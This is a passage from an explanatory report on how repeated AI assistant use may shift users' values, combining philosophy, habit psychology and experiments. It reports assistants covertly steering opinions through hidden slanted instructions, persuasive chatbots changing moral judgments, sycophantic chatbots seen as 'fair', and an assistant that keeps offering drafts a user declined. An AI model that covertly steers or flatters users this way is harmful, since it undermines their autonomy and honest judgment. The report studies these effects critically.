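The evidence is too weak for the argument. The experiments measured errors in classifying medical images and opinions about whether social media is good for society, and neither is a value in the sense used here. They also showed that people *did not* notice an influence, while the minimum condition is about whether people *could* notice it. The woman who changed gradually did not notice it happening, but one remark from a friend was enough to make her see it, so she seems to satisfy the condition. Buijsman and colleagues can answer that she could not endorse or reject the change while it was happening. That is true,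 but it is a stricter requirement than the one they began with.

Buijsman and colleagues propose two remedies to help people notice in time. The first is positive friction, which means designing a system to interrupt its user at chosen points so that she reflects. For instance, an assistant might ask the letter-writer what she remembers about the dead man before it offers a draft. Other researchers have proposed such friction for decisions about data privacy. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that its effect on reflection needs more testing. The second remedy is a system that adapts to its user's values, so that she doesn't have to examine every small push in a different direction. They think this matters most for people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, because chatbots tend to reflect American norms.

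Friction seems the safer of the two remedies, because an assistant that adapts to its user's values could preserve bad values as effectively as good ones. The man who grew up despising his neighbours' religion might have been slower to lose his contempt if an assistant had adapted to it.

Aboodi, a philosopher at LMU Munich, replied in 2025 with a commentary subtitled *A WEIRD Concern*. *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) summarises his two objections. He accepts that these shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but denies that they are a problem in themselves. He also argues that the concern with inauthenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures.

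In another article from the same year, Aboodi defends the worry that future generations will rely on artificial consultants without enough critical thinking. He argues only from outcomes, without assuming that autonomy or authenticity is valuable for its own sake. Even a consultant with a perfect record might mislead people when the stakes are high, and human critical thinking might then prevent a bad outcome. So he can object to some of the habits that worry Buijsman and colleagues, but for different reasons.

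An invented case helps to test his objection about manipulation. Suppose a blood-pressure tablet, as a side effect, gradually makes a woman stop caring about singing in a choir, which she used to love. Nobody manipulated her and she didn't notice the change, yet most people would think something bad had happened. Now suppose the tablet had instead made her stop caring about an old grudge against her brother. Hardly anyone would mind. The process is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she lost. This supports Aboodi. An unnoticed change seems bad when it takes away something worth having, and it's hard to see how going unnoticed makes it any worse.

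A remaining objection to the process is that it is unreliable. Tiredness, like a tablet, can instil a grudge as well as a love of choirs. When a value changes because someone was tired on forty evenings, the change gives her no reason to think the new value is better than the old one. This is a reason to re-examine the new value, but not to reject it. The same is true of a love of letter-writing that began with a parent and a birthday.

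How much survives Aboodi's objection depends on what counts as manipulation. Buijsman and colleagues note that some theorists define it by the manipulator's intentions and others by the manipulator's carelessness. If carelessness is enough, a company may be manipulating people when it trains an assistant to please them and never checks how else the assistant affects them. Aboodi's earlier work with Shlomo Cohen also suggests a fairly broad view. Aboodi and Cohen argue that when manipulation disrespects someone's autonomy, it disrespects her "deliberative project", her continuing effort to run her life by ideals, policies and plans she has committed herself to. If a woman has resolved to write letters and an assistant keeps hinting that they don't matter, it seems to interfere with such a project even if she reasons as well as ever. On a broad view of manipulation, then, both sides can condemn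 the steering. They still disagree about the slide, where nobody was careless or hinted at anything.

In their 2026 answer, Buijsman and colleagues maintain that alienation from one's identity is a problem that designers of AI systems need to consider. This is persuasive in some cases. If the woman who slid read a diary of her two years and was appalled, she would have a complaint whether or not anyone had manipulated her. But a shift is inauthentic in their sense only if it escapes a person's notice and also estranges her from who she takes herself to be. If she read the diary and shrugged, it's unclear that she is alienated from anything. The answer therefore covers fewer people than a general concern about unnoticed change would, and it may leave out the contented users who worry critics of AI most.

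On the cultural objection, they cite evidence that language models align with US cultural values. That supports the claim that users elsewhere are under some pressure to change, but it doesn't show that those users have reason to care about authenticity. For example, a man in whose family the eldest son has a duty to write to the bereaved may have no interest in being true to himself. He could still object to an assistant that gradually led him to think of the duty as optional, because he thinks it isn't. Aboodi's point gives a reason not to describe this harm as a loss of authenticity, but the man can still describe it as a loss of duty.

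### Which self should judge

The letter-writer's earlier and later selves disagree about whether the slide took away something worth having, and it isn't obvious that either is the better judge. The earlier self had not tried the alternative, and the later self, who has, may have forgotten what the writing was like.

If L. A. Paul is right that people can lack adequate reasons in advance for a change in their own standards, the earlier self's standards alone can't settle whether the later values are worse. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests that someone facing such a choice might ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. A person deciding whether to have a child can sensibly ask that, but the woman who slid never faced a single choice at which she could have asked it, and an evening with an AI draft didn't seem transformative.

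Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the problem more like a decision by a group. The members are the person's past, present and future selves, and she chooses by taking a weighted average of what they value. A simple version with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Say the earlier self rates a life of writing her own letters at 8 and a life of using the assistant at 3, while the later self rates them at 2 and 7. If the earlier self gets weight *w* and the later self gets the rest, the two options score:

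- writing her own letters: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- using the assistant: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

The scores are equal when *w* is one half, and otherwise the option preferred by the self with more weight scores higher. The averaging is useful because it makes a person state how much each self should count, but it can't settle this case, because the two selves would disagree about the weights. The later self with the new ratings also exists only because the woman started using the assistant. If she hadn't, the average would have included a different later self, who would probably still have liked writing letters.

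Some AI alignment researchers look at how a person's values changed rather than asking which self is right. They borrow the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it can describe an institution's procedures as opposed to its decisions. On this view, a change of value is illegitimate if something significantly impeded the person's ability to direct the change and correct its course. Recommender systems are their standard example of a technology that can exploit how malleable people's values are.

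This approach handles the man and his neighbours better than Christman's earlier test did. Nothing stopped him from examining his new friendliness and changing course, so the change can be legitimate even though his younger self would have fought it. The steered letter-writer's case is different because the assistant's hidden framing impeded her ability to direct what was happening. The woman who slid is somewhere in between. She could have written a letter herself on any evening, though each month without practice made it a little harder. The account sets no threshold for when that difficulty becomes a significant impediment, and reasonable people could disagree about her.

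AI might also help a person confront the conflict between the two selves. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisors that personalise their advice. Such an advisor has to work from some version of its user's values, but the values she states, the values she aspires to and how she behaves may differ. The letter-writer might say that condolences should be personal, hope to become someone who visits the bereaved, and in practice send whatever the assistant drafts. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor involves the user in the deliberation and the decision, and presses her about these discrepancies. He thinks this should protect her against "value hijacking".

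The behaviour Lang has in mind includes past behaviour, which matters for drift. Once the letter-writer has fully changed her mind, her stated values match her present conduct, and an advisor that looked only at those would find nothing to ask about. An advisor with a longer record could point out that she used to write these letters herself and ask what had changed, much as her friend did. But the company that runs the advisor also decides which discrepancies it raises, and a company that sells letter-drafting may not want to raise this one.

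### Keeping the means to reconsider

The strongest case against drift doesn't assume that the old value was right. John Stuart Mill argued that people have often been wrong about what is good, and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds. Drift can weaken that ability more than a reasoned change has to. Someone can find out in an evening what an assistant can do with a condolence letter, but may need many evenings to find out again what it is like to write a good one. Having lost the skill, they may judge writing such letters by how unpleasant it is to do badly.

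This argument can also count against people who refuse to use AI, if they have never tried it on anything they care about. They can correct their ignorance in an evening, though, and the letter-writer can't. If she had kept up her skill and her memory of what the writing was like, the argument would give her no reason to regret that she had stopped valuing it.

For high-risk work that people share with AI, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people sometimes do the task without the system, much like the regular training that pilots and doctors already do. They intend this to preserve skill. It would also give the letter-writer a recent experience of writing to compare with the drafts. If she still saw no point in writing, she would at least be judging something she had done that year.

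## How repeated use could change what people value

Practising without the assistant, as Buijsman and colleagues recommend, would affect people differently depending on why they had stopped writing. Someone who was only out of practice might regain the skill and keep writing, while someone who no longer saw the point might finish the exercise and return to the assistant with relief. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways in which repetition changes what people do, feel and want. They developed most of these ideas by studying things like noises, nonsense words and cigarettes, so applying them to AI is conjecture. Only some of the proposed processes would change what a person values, and some allow the person's own reasons to play a part.

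### Unease that fades

Psychologists use the word "habituation" more narrowly than this report has so far. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, in which a response weakens because the stimulus is repeated and not because the senses or muscles are tired. Someone who moves in beside a railway jumps at the first few trains and soon stops noticing them. The letter-writer's slight discomfort at her first AI draft could have faded the same way.

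A habituated response recovers at least partly after a break, though it fades faster with each new round of repetition. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* extends these rules to rewards, and predicts that an animal working for a reward will slow down during a session and start the next one more vigorously. Habituation can also be specific to the setting where it happened, according to *Context-Specific Habituation*, a 2021 review by Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti. So if the letter-writer had only habituated, she should feel some of the old unease after six months without the assistant, or on first asking it for a eulogy, whereas there is no particular reason to expect the unease to return if she had changed her mind.

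Habituation doesn't require reasons, since even sea slugs habituate. It weakens a person's response to something without necessarily changing how much they value it. A surgeon can stop flinching at blood and still think that bleeding matters. Habituation threatens values indirectly, because someone whose unease has faded has less to prompt the kind of inquiry that Dewey described. It can also make AI less appealing, because the pleasure of an evening freed up by AI should fade too.

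### Wanting more without liking more

People can also come to use something more without enjoying it more. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory, which separates liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. On this theory, certain brain dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking. In some vulnerable people, drugs make those systems lastingly oversensitive, so they want the drugs more without liking them more. Liking and wanting normally rise and fall together, and *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the most prominent exception. An addict can want a drug intensely long after it has stopped giving any pleasure.

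This kind of wanting need not depend on reasons at all. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it may be unconscious and need not have a conscious goal. If it affected the letter-writer, she would open the assistant more and more often, perhaps before she had thought about what to write, without enjoying it any more than before. She could still believe that the letters she wrote herself were worth more, and wish to stop using the assistant, as many smokers wish to stop smoking. So evidence that people want to use AI more than they enjoy using it would be evidence of something like a compulsion, not of a change in their values.

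It's also unclear how far the theory extends beyond drugs. Robinson and Berridge discuss only a potential role for it in behavioural addictions. It probably doesn't apply well to condolence letters, because few people write them often. It may apply better to a chatbot that someone talks to every night, and researchers have looked for the split between liking and wanting in month-long trials of chatbot use.

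### Growing fond of the familiar

In 1967, a student at Oregon State University attended a speech class inside a big black bag. According to the professor, the other students were hostile at first, then curious, and finally friendly. Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) opens with this story and proposes that repeated exposure to a thing is enough to improve people's attitude towards it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that people can perceive the thing, even if they don't use it or get anything from it.

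Zajonc asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, most of them chose the word that appeared more often in print. This correlation is weak evidence that exposure causes liking, because people may write more about what they like, so he also drew on experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. Zajonc (2001) described the effect as robust across cultures and species, and reported that it occurs even when people can't consciously perceive what they are shown.

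If mere exposure matters here, both regular users and people who only receive AI-drafted letters should come to like them more. Habituation predicts instead that any early delight among regular users will wear off. Researchers could compare these predictions, but a person can become fonder of AI drafts and still value writing her own letters as much as before.

Zajonc's result is also difficult to apply to AI. He pointed out that studies of contact between racial groups could not isolate the effect of exposure, because people in contact also cooperate, depend on one another and get rewards. Someone who uses an assistant likewise gets much more from it than exposure.

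### Coming to value what one has chosen

After people choose between two things, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises several decades of research on this effect. The earliest explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. For example, someone who thinks she ought to write her own letters may feel this discomfort after sending one that AI wrote. She can ease it by deciding that writing her own letters was never so important.

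This explanation resembles the fable of the fox and the grapes, but it fits the letter-writer better because she turned down an option that was still open to her. It also predicts that choice matters. If her employer made her use an assistant for letters to bereaved clients, she would have little conflict to resolve, so her view of letter-writing should change less than if she had chosen to use one.

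The rival explanation is self-perception, the idea that people may work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do, as an observer would. The letter-writer, for example, notices that she has used the assistant eleven times and concludes that she can't object to it much.

A change in values caused by dissonance isn't based on reasons, because wanting to feel better is not evidence about whether writing matters. Self-perception is harder to classify. The letter-writer concludes that she doesn't mind, and she could state her grounds for believing this about herself, but those grounds have no bearing on whether she should mind. If she treats the belief as settling that question, her value has changed for a reason that doesn't support the change.

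Kanwal and Tran report that choices change preferences most often when the preference was already weak or uncertain. A woman who had thought about why she wrote her own letters would therefore be fairly safe from such a change. But people like her may be rare, since Bardi and Goodwin point out that people hold many values as truisms. People also tend to persist with a course of action they have invested in, even when stopping would be best. Someone who had spent months teaching an assistant her style might keep using it for that reason alone.

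### Losing the skill

A person who stops practising a skill gets worse at it, and doing the task unassisted then takes her more time and effort. If it now takes her three evenings, that is a good reason to use an assistant, although she may never have decided to let the skill go. Any change in what she values would come later, if she began to think less of doing the task herself because it had become difficult. Losing the motivation to do a task unaided is a different effect, and researchers have measured it separately.

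A loss of skill and a loss of value can look identical to an observer. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let *w* be how much writing a letter unaided is worth to the letter-writer, and *e* the effort it takes her, on the same scale. She writes unaided if *w* is greater than *e*. At first, *w* = 6 and *e* = 4, so she writes unaided.

Suppose she lets the assistant do part of the work each month. In model A, she loses skill, and *e* rises by 0.5 each month. In model B, she keeps her skill but cares less, and *w* falls by 0.5 each month. The table shows the values at the start of each month.

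| | Model A: worth *w* | Model A: effort *e* | Model B: worth *w* | Model B: effort *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Month 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Month 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Month 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Month 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| After practice | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In month 5, *w* no longer exceeds *e* in either model, and she hands the letters over completely. Her behaviour is identical in both models every month. If she then practises until *e* is back to 4 in model A, she returns to writing, because *w* is still 6. In model B, practice makes no difference, because *e* never changed. She still values writing at only 4, so she stays with the assistant.

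A return to practice can therefore separate two explanations that behaviour alone can't, but it can miss a partial fall in *w*. If each month raises *e* by 0.25 and lowers *w* by 0.25, she again switches in month 5, when both equal 5, and practice again brings her back, since 5 is greater than 4. She now values writing less than she did, but her return shows only that *w* is still above 4.

Failing to return is also ambiguous in real life. She might still think the writing is worthwhile but be unable to break the habit of opening the assistant, which is the wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe. The practice might also raise *w* by reminding her of what she used to get out of a letter. It would help if a researcher asked her what she thinks of the writing before and after the practice.

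### The habit as an investment

Economists have a standard model of habits, which Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, built to show that even strong addictions can be rational. They applied it to television, religion and jogging as well as to drugs. A person's wellbeing at time *t* is

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

where *c* is how much she consumes of the habit-forming good, which here means letters she hands to the assistant, and *y* is everything else she consumes. *S* is the stock of habit that her past consumption has built up. The stock changes at the rate

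d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − *δS*(*t*) − *h*[*D*(*t*)]

Each letter she hands over adds to the stock. *δ* (delta) is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off by themselves. *D* is what she spends on changing the stock deliberately, for example on a writing course, and *h* converts that spending into a change in the stock. Looking ahead from today, she tries to make the following total as large as her money allows:

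*U*(0) = ∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*σt*) *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)] d*t*

The integral adds up her wellbeing from now until the end of her life at time *T*. Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not effort. *σ* (sigma) is the rate at which she discounts the future, so when *σ* is high, next year counts for much less than today.

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. In a simplified version without deliberate spending, this happens when

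(*σ* + 2*δ*)*α*<sub>cs</sub> > −*α*<sub>ss</sub>

Here *α*<sub>cs</sub> measures how much a larger stock increases the benefit of one more unit of the good. *α*<sub>ss</sub> is negative, and its size measures how quickly further additions to the stock become less welcome. The inequality means that the habit increases her desire for the good by more than her growing concern about the future consequences reduces it. People who discount the future heavily meet the condition more easily.

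Suppose the letter-writer knows on the first evening that handing over one letter will make her readier to hand over the next, and has considered the effects on every later year of her life. She prefers a future with the habit to one without it. Becker and Murphy describe her present and later behaviour as parts of "a consistent maximizing plan", so a person who foresees the habit counts as choosing it. Her later dependence is a drawback she accepted, much as someone who takes a job abroad accepts some homesickness.

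The model can also explain why one bad winter might matter. When a habit is strong, there can be a tipping point in the stock, below which consumption falls to nothing and above which it grows. Becker and Murphy argue that temporary stress can push even a rational person past this point, and give the example of soldiers who became addicted to heroin or alcohol in Vietnam. Four deaths in six weeks might do the same to the letter-writer. She would then keep using the assistant after the winter ended, although in an ordinary winter she would have tried it once and given it up.

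The woman who slid doesn't fit this model well, because she didn't foresee what the habit would do. Becker and Murphy can represent short-sightedness only as a very high *σ*, and they wonder whether someone who largely ignores the future should count as rational. But a high *σ* describes a person who knows what the habit will do and hardly cares. She may have cared a great deal about the next ten years without knowing that a stock was building up.

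Economists can test for foresight by looking at how people respond to future prices. A smoker who looks ahead will cut down as soon as she hears that cigarette prices will rise, because smoking now makes quitting harder later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this was very fragile. It then examined US state taxes that legislators had passed but not yet put into force, and found that smoking fell in advance. Researchers could do the same for AI by checking whether users cut back when a company announces a price rise for next year. But smokers had decades of public warnings to learn from. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was down by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. People who use AI for personal letters have had no comparable information about the habit's long-term effects.

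The model also assumes that the function *u* never changes, so the letter-writer's underlying tastes stay the same and only her stock of habit changes. The model therefore can't represent a change of value as distinct from a change of preference. It also can't distinguish model A from model B, since a growing stock could make her use the assistant more either by making writing take more effort or by making it worth less.

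### Baselines that shift between generations

A value can disappear from a society even if no individual gives it up. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued in 1995 that each generation of researchers in his field took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from that point, so the profession underestimated the decline over a century. The psychologist Peter Kahn described a similar pattern in how people regard nature, which he called environmental generational amnesia. People treat the surroundings they knew as children as the norm, even if those were already damaged. In Houston, he and a colleague interviewed children who understood what air pollution was, but many of them didn't think their own city had any.

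Suppose the letter-writer has a granddaughter who grows up in a house where an assistant has always drafted the letters. She never held the view that people should write their own, so none of her values has changed. Nothing has bypassed her reasons either, so her case isn't drift as defined here. But she may never hear the reasons for the older view, which would leave her unable to weigh them.

Under this mechanism, people born at different times would hold different views, even if each person's view stayed the same for life. Kanwal and Tran cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that societies' values change this way, because early circumstances shape people's core values and younger generations gradually replace older ones. A study that followed the letter-writer and her friends for thirty years could miss such a change.

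The comparison with fish is imperfect. A young researcher who looks up old catch records learns that she was wrong about how many fish there used to be. If the granddaughter finds a box of letters from the 1950s, she learns that people used to write their own, but she still has to decide whether they were right to care about writing them themselves.

### Frameworks for drift in AI use

Several frameworks from 2026 describe how long-term AI use might change people. All are theoretical, and none is based on measured changes in people's values.

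*Algorithmic Habituation* (2026) describes users gradually adjusting to the regularities of AI systems. The AI picks up patterns in what a user asks for, and the user learns what sort of answer to expect. She then makes less effort, questions the answers less, and settles into a narrower routine, which strengthens the patterns again. A formula offered as a rough guide summarises the loop:

*H*<sub>t+1</sub> = *H*<sub>t</sub> + *α* × *f*(*I*<sub>t</sub>, *E*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>)

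*H* is a person's level of habituation at time *t*, *I* is how intensively they use AI, *E* is how settled their expectations are, and *P* is how regular the patterns are. *α* sets the speed of the process, and *f* is a function nobody has yet specified. The formula has no term for forgetting, although ordinary habituation partly reverses after a break and Becker and Murphy's stock wears off. The framework also includes "moral habituation", in which people who are used to delegating decisions check them less for ethical problems. This comes closest to a change in values, but people can stop looking for ethical problems and still care about them.

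A simulation model points in the opposite direction. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant builds up a picture of its user's values from past interactions, and her reliance on it pulls her towards that picture:

Δ*V* = *α*(*M* − *V*)

*V* stands for the user's present values, *M* for the assistant's picture of them, and *α* now for the strength of the assistant's influence. To use invented numbers again, suppose the assistant learned years ago that the letter-writer rated writing her own letters at 6, and she now rates it at 4. If *α* is 0.1, the first pull moves her back up to 4.2. Repeated use would then slow drift or even reverse it. But this depends on what the assistant has learned. If she has only asked it for drafts, it has little evidence that she values writing.

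Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how AI systems may change people. One of these, reflective endorsement, is based on how the whole course of a change looks given the preferences the person ends up with. Someone who drifted into new preferences and is content with them would pass, as she passes Christman's later test. Much would therefore depend on Kanwal and Tran's other limits, which concern manipulation and false beliefs.

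*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) uses "drift" in yet another sense, to describe changes in the AI's output. As a shared history builds up, the system relies more on that history and less on what the user has just written. In Yao's example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to write a report, and the system treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. An assistant like that might keep offering the letter-writer drafts after she had said she wanted to write this one herself.

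The most practical proposal is to help people monitor their own thinking better. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* suggests four simple rules. Before starting, users decide whether the AI is to be a tool, an adviser or something else. If an answer feels unusually smooth, they ask for the strongest counterargument. Every week or so, they check whether they keep asking the same question in different words. Before acting on anything important, they make an independent check or wait. Under this framework, drift is harmful only in some cases, since repeated use can also help people learn. The paper leaves testing the rules to future research.

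The rules are mainly meant to stop people becoming too confident in what an AI tells them, and they would need to be adapted to protect values. Most of them start from something the user can notice, such as a feeling of certainty. The letter-writer would have to notice that a feeling had gone, which is much harder. She might do better to write down now why she cares about writing her own letters, and reread it in a year.

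## Experiments with a single AI conversation or writing session

The letter-writer has no record of what she valued before she used an assistant, but researchers running experiments can often get such a record by questioning participants beforehand. Several teams have measured people's values, moral judgments or opinions around one short session with an AI system to find out whether the session changed anything, whether people noticed, and in some cases how long the change lasted. None asked about unassisted experience, so their results bear on the letter-writer only indirectly.

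### How psychologists measure values

The most widely used theory of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), it began with ten basic values, including achievement, tradition, benevolence and self-direction (independence of thought and action). Schwartz later divided them into nineteen. He arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, someone who values power highly will tend to value benevolence less.

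The circle has four broad regions. Openness to change and self-enhancement (personal success and dominance over others) have a personal focus. Conservation (tradition and stability) and self-transcendence (the welfare of others) have a social focus.

The current questionnaire describes 57 people in about a line each, and respondents rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from her scores, because someone who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 to everything. The adjusted scores show how she ranks her priorities, but they may not show much about condolence letters. If the letter-writer used to write them out of benevolence, and now has AI write them while caring about the families as much as ever, her scores could be identical before and after.

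Questionnaire answers can also reflect a passing mood. Russo and colleagues note that a song or a film can bring pleasure to mind as a value even in someone who doesn't usually think it important. That person would probably rate pleasure higher just after the film than she would have that morning. Psychologists therefore distinguish the values that are active during one judgment from a person's lasting hierarchy of values. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to change people's values, and only two included another measurement weeks or months later.

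### A chatbot that gave no advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, by Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai, gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner likes living. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and completed a third of Schwartz's questionnaire.

AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Three groups of 50 people discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended anything, and did not mention any values in its instructions. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply to it.

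The main score was the difference between personal and social focus:

(4·OC + 3·SE)/10·(10/7) − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

or, more simply,

(4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (CO + ST)/2

OC, SE, CO and ST are a person's adjusted scores for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The weights reflect how many questions cover each. A score of zero means equal emphasis on both sides. Every group began slightly on the social side.

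After the conversation, the chatbot groups had moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the group that only read. These differences were moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (*d*), a measure of how much people's scores vary. Most of the movement came from people rating personal success more highly (self-enhancement). Before adjustment, their ratings of concern for others had changed little.

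By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the groups no longer differed reliably. About a third of the gap closed because the reading group's score rose, and the rest because the chatbot groups' scores fell. For the first time, people in the chatbot groups varied less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though not in which values they favoured. It isn't clear what this means.

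All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots share a leaning towards the priorities of Western, educated and rich societies. But the conversation took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading and required at least five messages, so the design can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of extra reflection. Thinking longer about the same dilemmas might also explain the common direction.

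If reflection caused the change, it doesn't seem to have led people to a considered new view. Someone who had concluded that personal success matters more than she used to think would probably still have thought so six minutes later. The quick return looks more like an effect of the film than drift or reasoned change.

### Chats designed to change moral judgments

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found an effect that lasted much longer, using a chatbot designed to persuade. The study recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong (average age 23). Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Four of the chats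 were about the act, and the other four were small talk, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

In the chats about the act, the chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. It argued for strictness with only 26 people in the follow-up, whose average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings after small talk did not change reliably.

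Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. They report very large effects within each direction, with *d* above 2 for strictness at the follow-up. When they directly compared persuasive chats with small talk, the effects were much smaller, 0.18 at first and 0.41 after two weeks.

The change in ratings could also partly reflect regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway. Suppose a woman usually thinks the teacher's act deserves about a 6 but happens to answer 8 on the day. The chatbot argues for leniency, and two weeks later she answers 6, as she probably would have done without it. The small-talk ratings don't fully control for this, because their average was already close to the middle.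 Teng and colleagues report that supplementary analyses ruled out this explanation. The most convincing check would compare ratings after persuasive chats with ratings after small talk, for acts whose first ratings were equally high or equally low.

Even if the whole effect is real, it may not be a change in values. Participants could become more lenient about the teacher because the chatbot raised a consideration they had missed, while still caring about children as much as before. Participants who made small talk instead had no chance to think about the act, so this experiment also can't separate persuasion from reflection.

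The different measures may also explain why this effect lasted but the shift towards personal focus did not. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so participants could remember an argument or their own last answer. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma, so remembering the previous conversation was less useful.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

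An AI system can also influence people while they write, without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Two-thirds had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and hidden instructions made it favour one side.

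People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect went beyond accepting suggested text. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still tended to argue the assistant's side, though less than those who rushed.

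Participants' answers to a survey after the writing showed the same slant. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant. The effects were small, with *d* around 0.2 in each direction.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the study, because they worried that people asked in advance would feel committed to their answers. These answers still differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant, presumably because some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. Any study that asks people to look back could have this problem. For example, the letter-writer might sincerely but mistakenly report that she never cared very much about writing the letters herself.

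Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others returned to slanted assistants in two later experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, the second of which dealt with the problem of memory. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those with a slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. A group that read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing shifted less, which suggests that the arguments alone don't account for the effect. But people may have read the list less carefully than suggestions that appeared in the middle of their own sentences.

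In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not.

Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause. She mentions three possible causes: dissonance, self-perception, and the assistant's arguments being easier to bring to mind. If the last explanation is right, the effect might fade as quickly as the shift in the Reddit experiment, but nobody measured opinions again weeks later to check.

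### Whether people noticed

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of users in the 2026 experiments thought the slanted assistants were fair. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant agreed with them, compared with 30% when it didn't. The Transmitter reports that participants in experiments with sycophantic chatbots, which tend to affirm what users already think, also often called the chatbots "objective" or "fair". So an assistant that went along with the letter-writer's growing indifference might well seem neutral to her.

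The evidence that people fail to notice changes in their own opinions is weaker than the evidence that they fail to notice an assistant's slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked people whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34% of those it agreed with said yes, as did about 20% of those it contradicted. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who approved of social media by only ten percentage points, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right. The ten points are a minimum, since some people could have shifted slightly without changing their answer, but we can't tell from these figures whether the people who changed were the ones who didn't notice.

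The other two experiments provide even less evidence about awareness. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing or likeable than the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware, but people can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing with them. Rahman and colleagues never asked participants whether they had noticed a shift. They found only that participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who had shifted.

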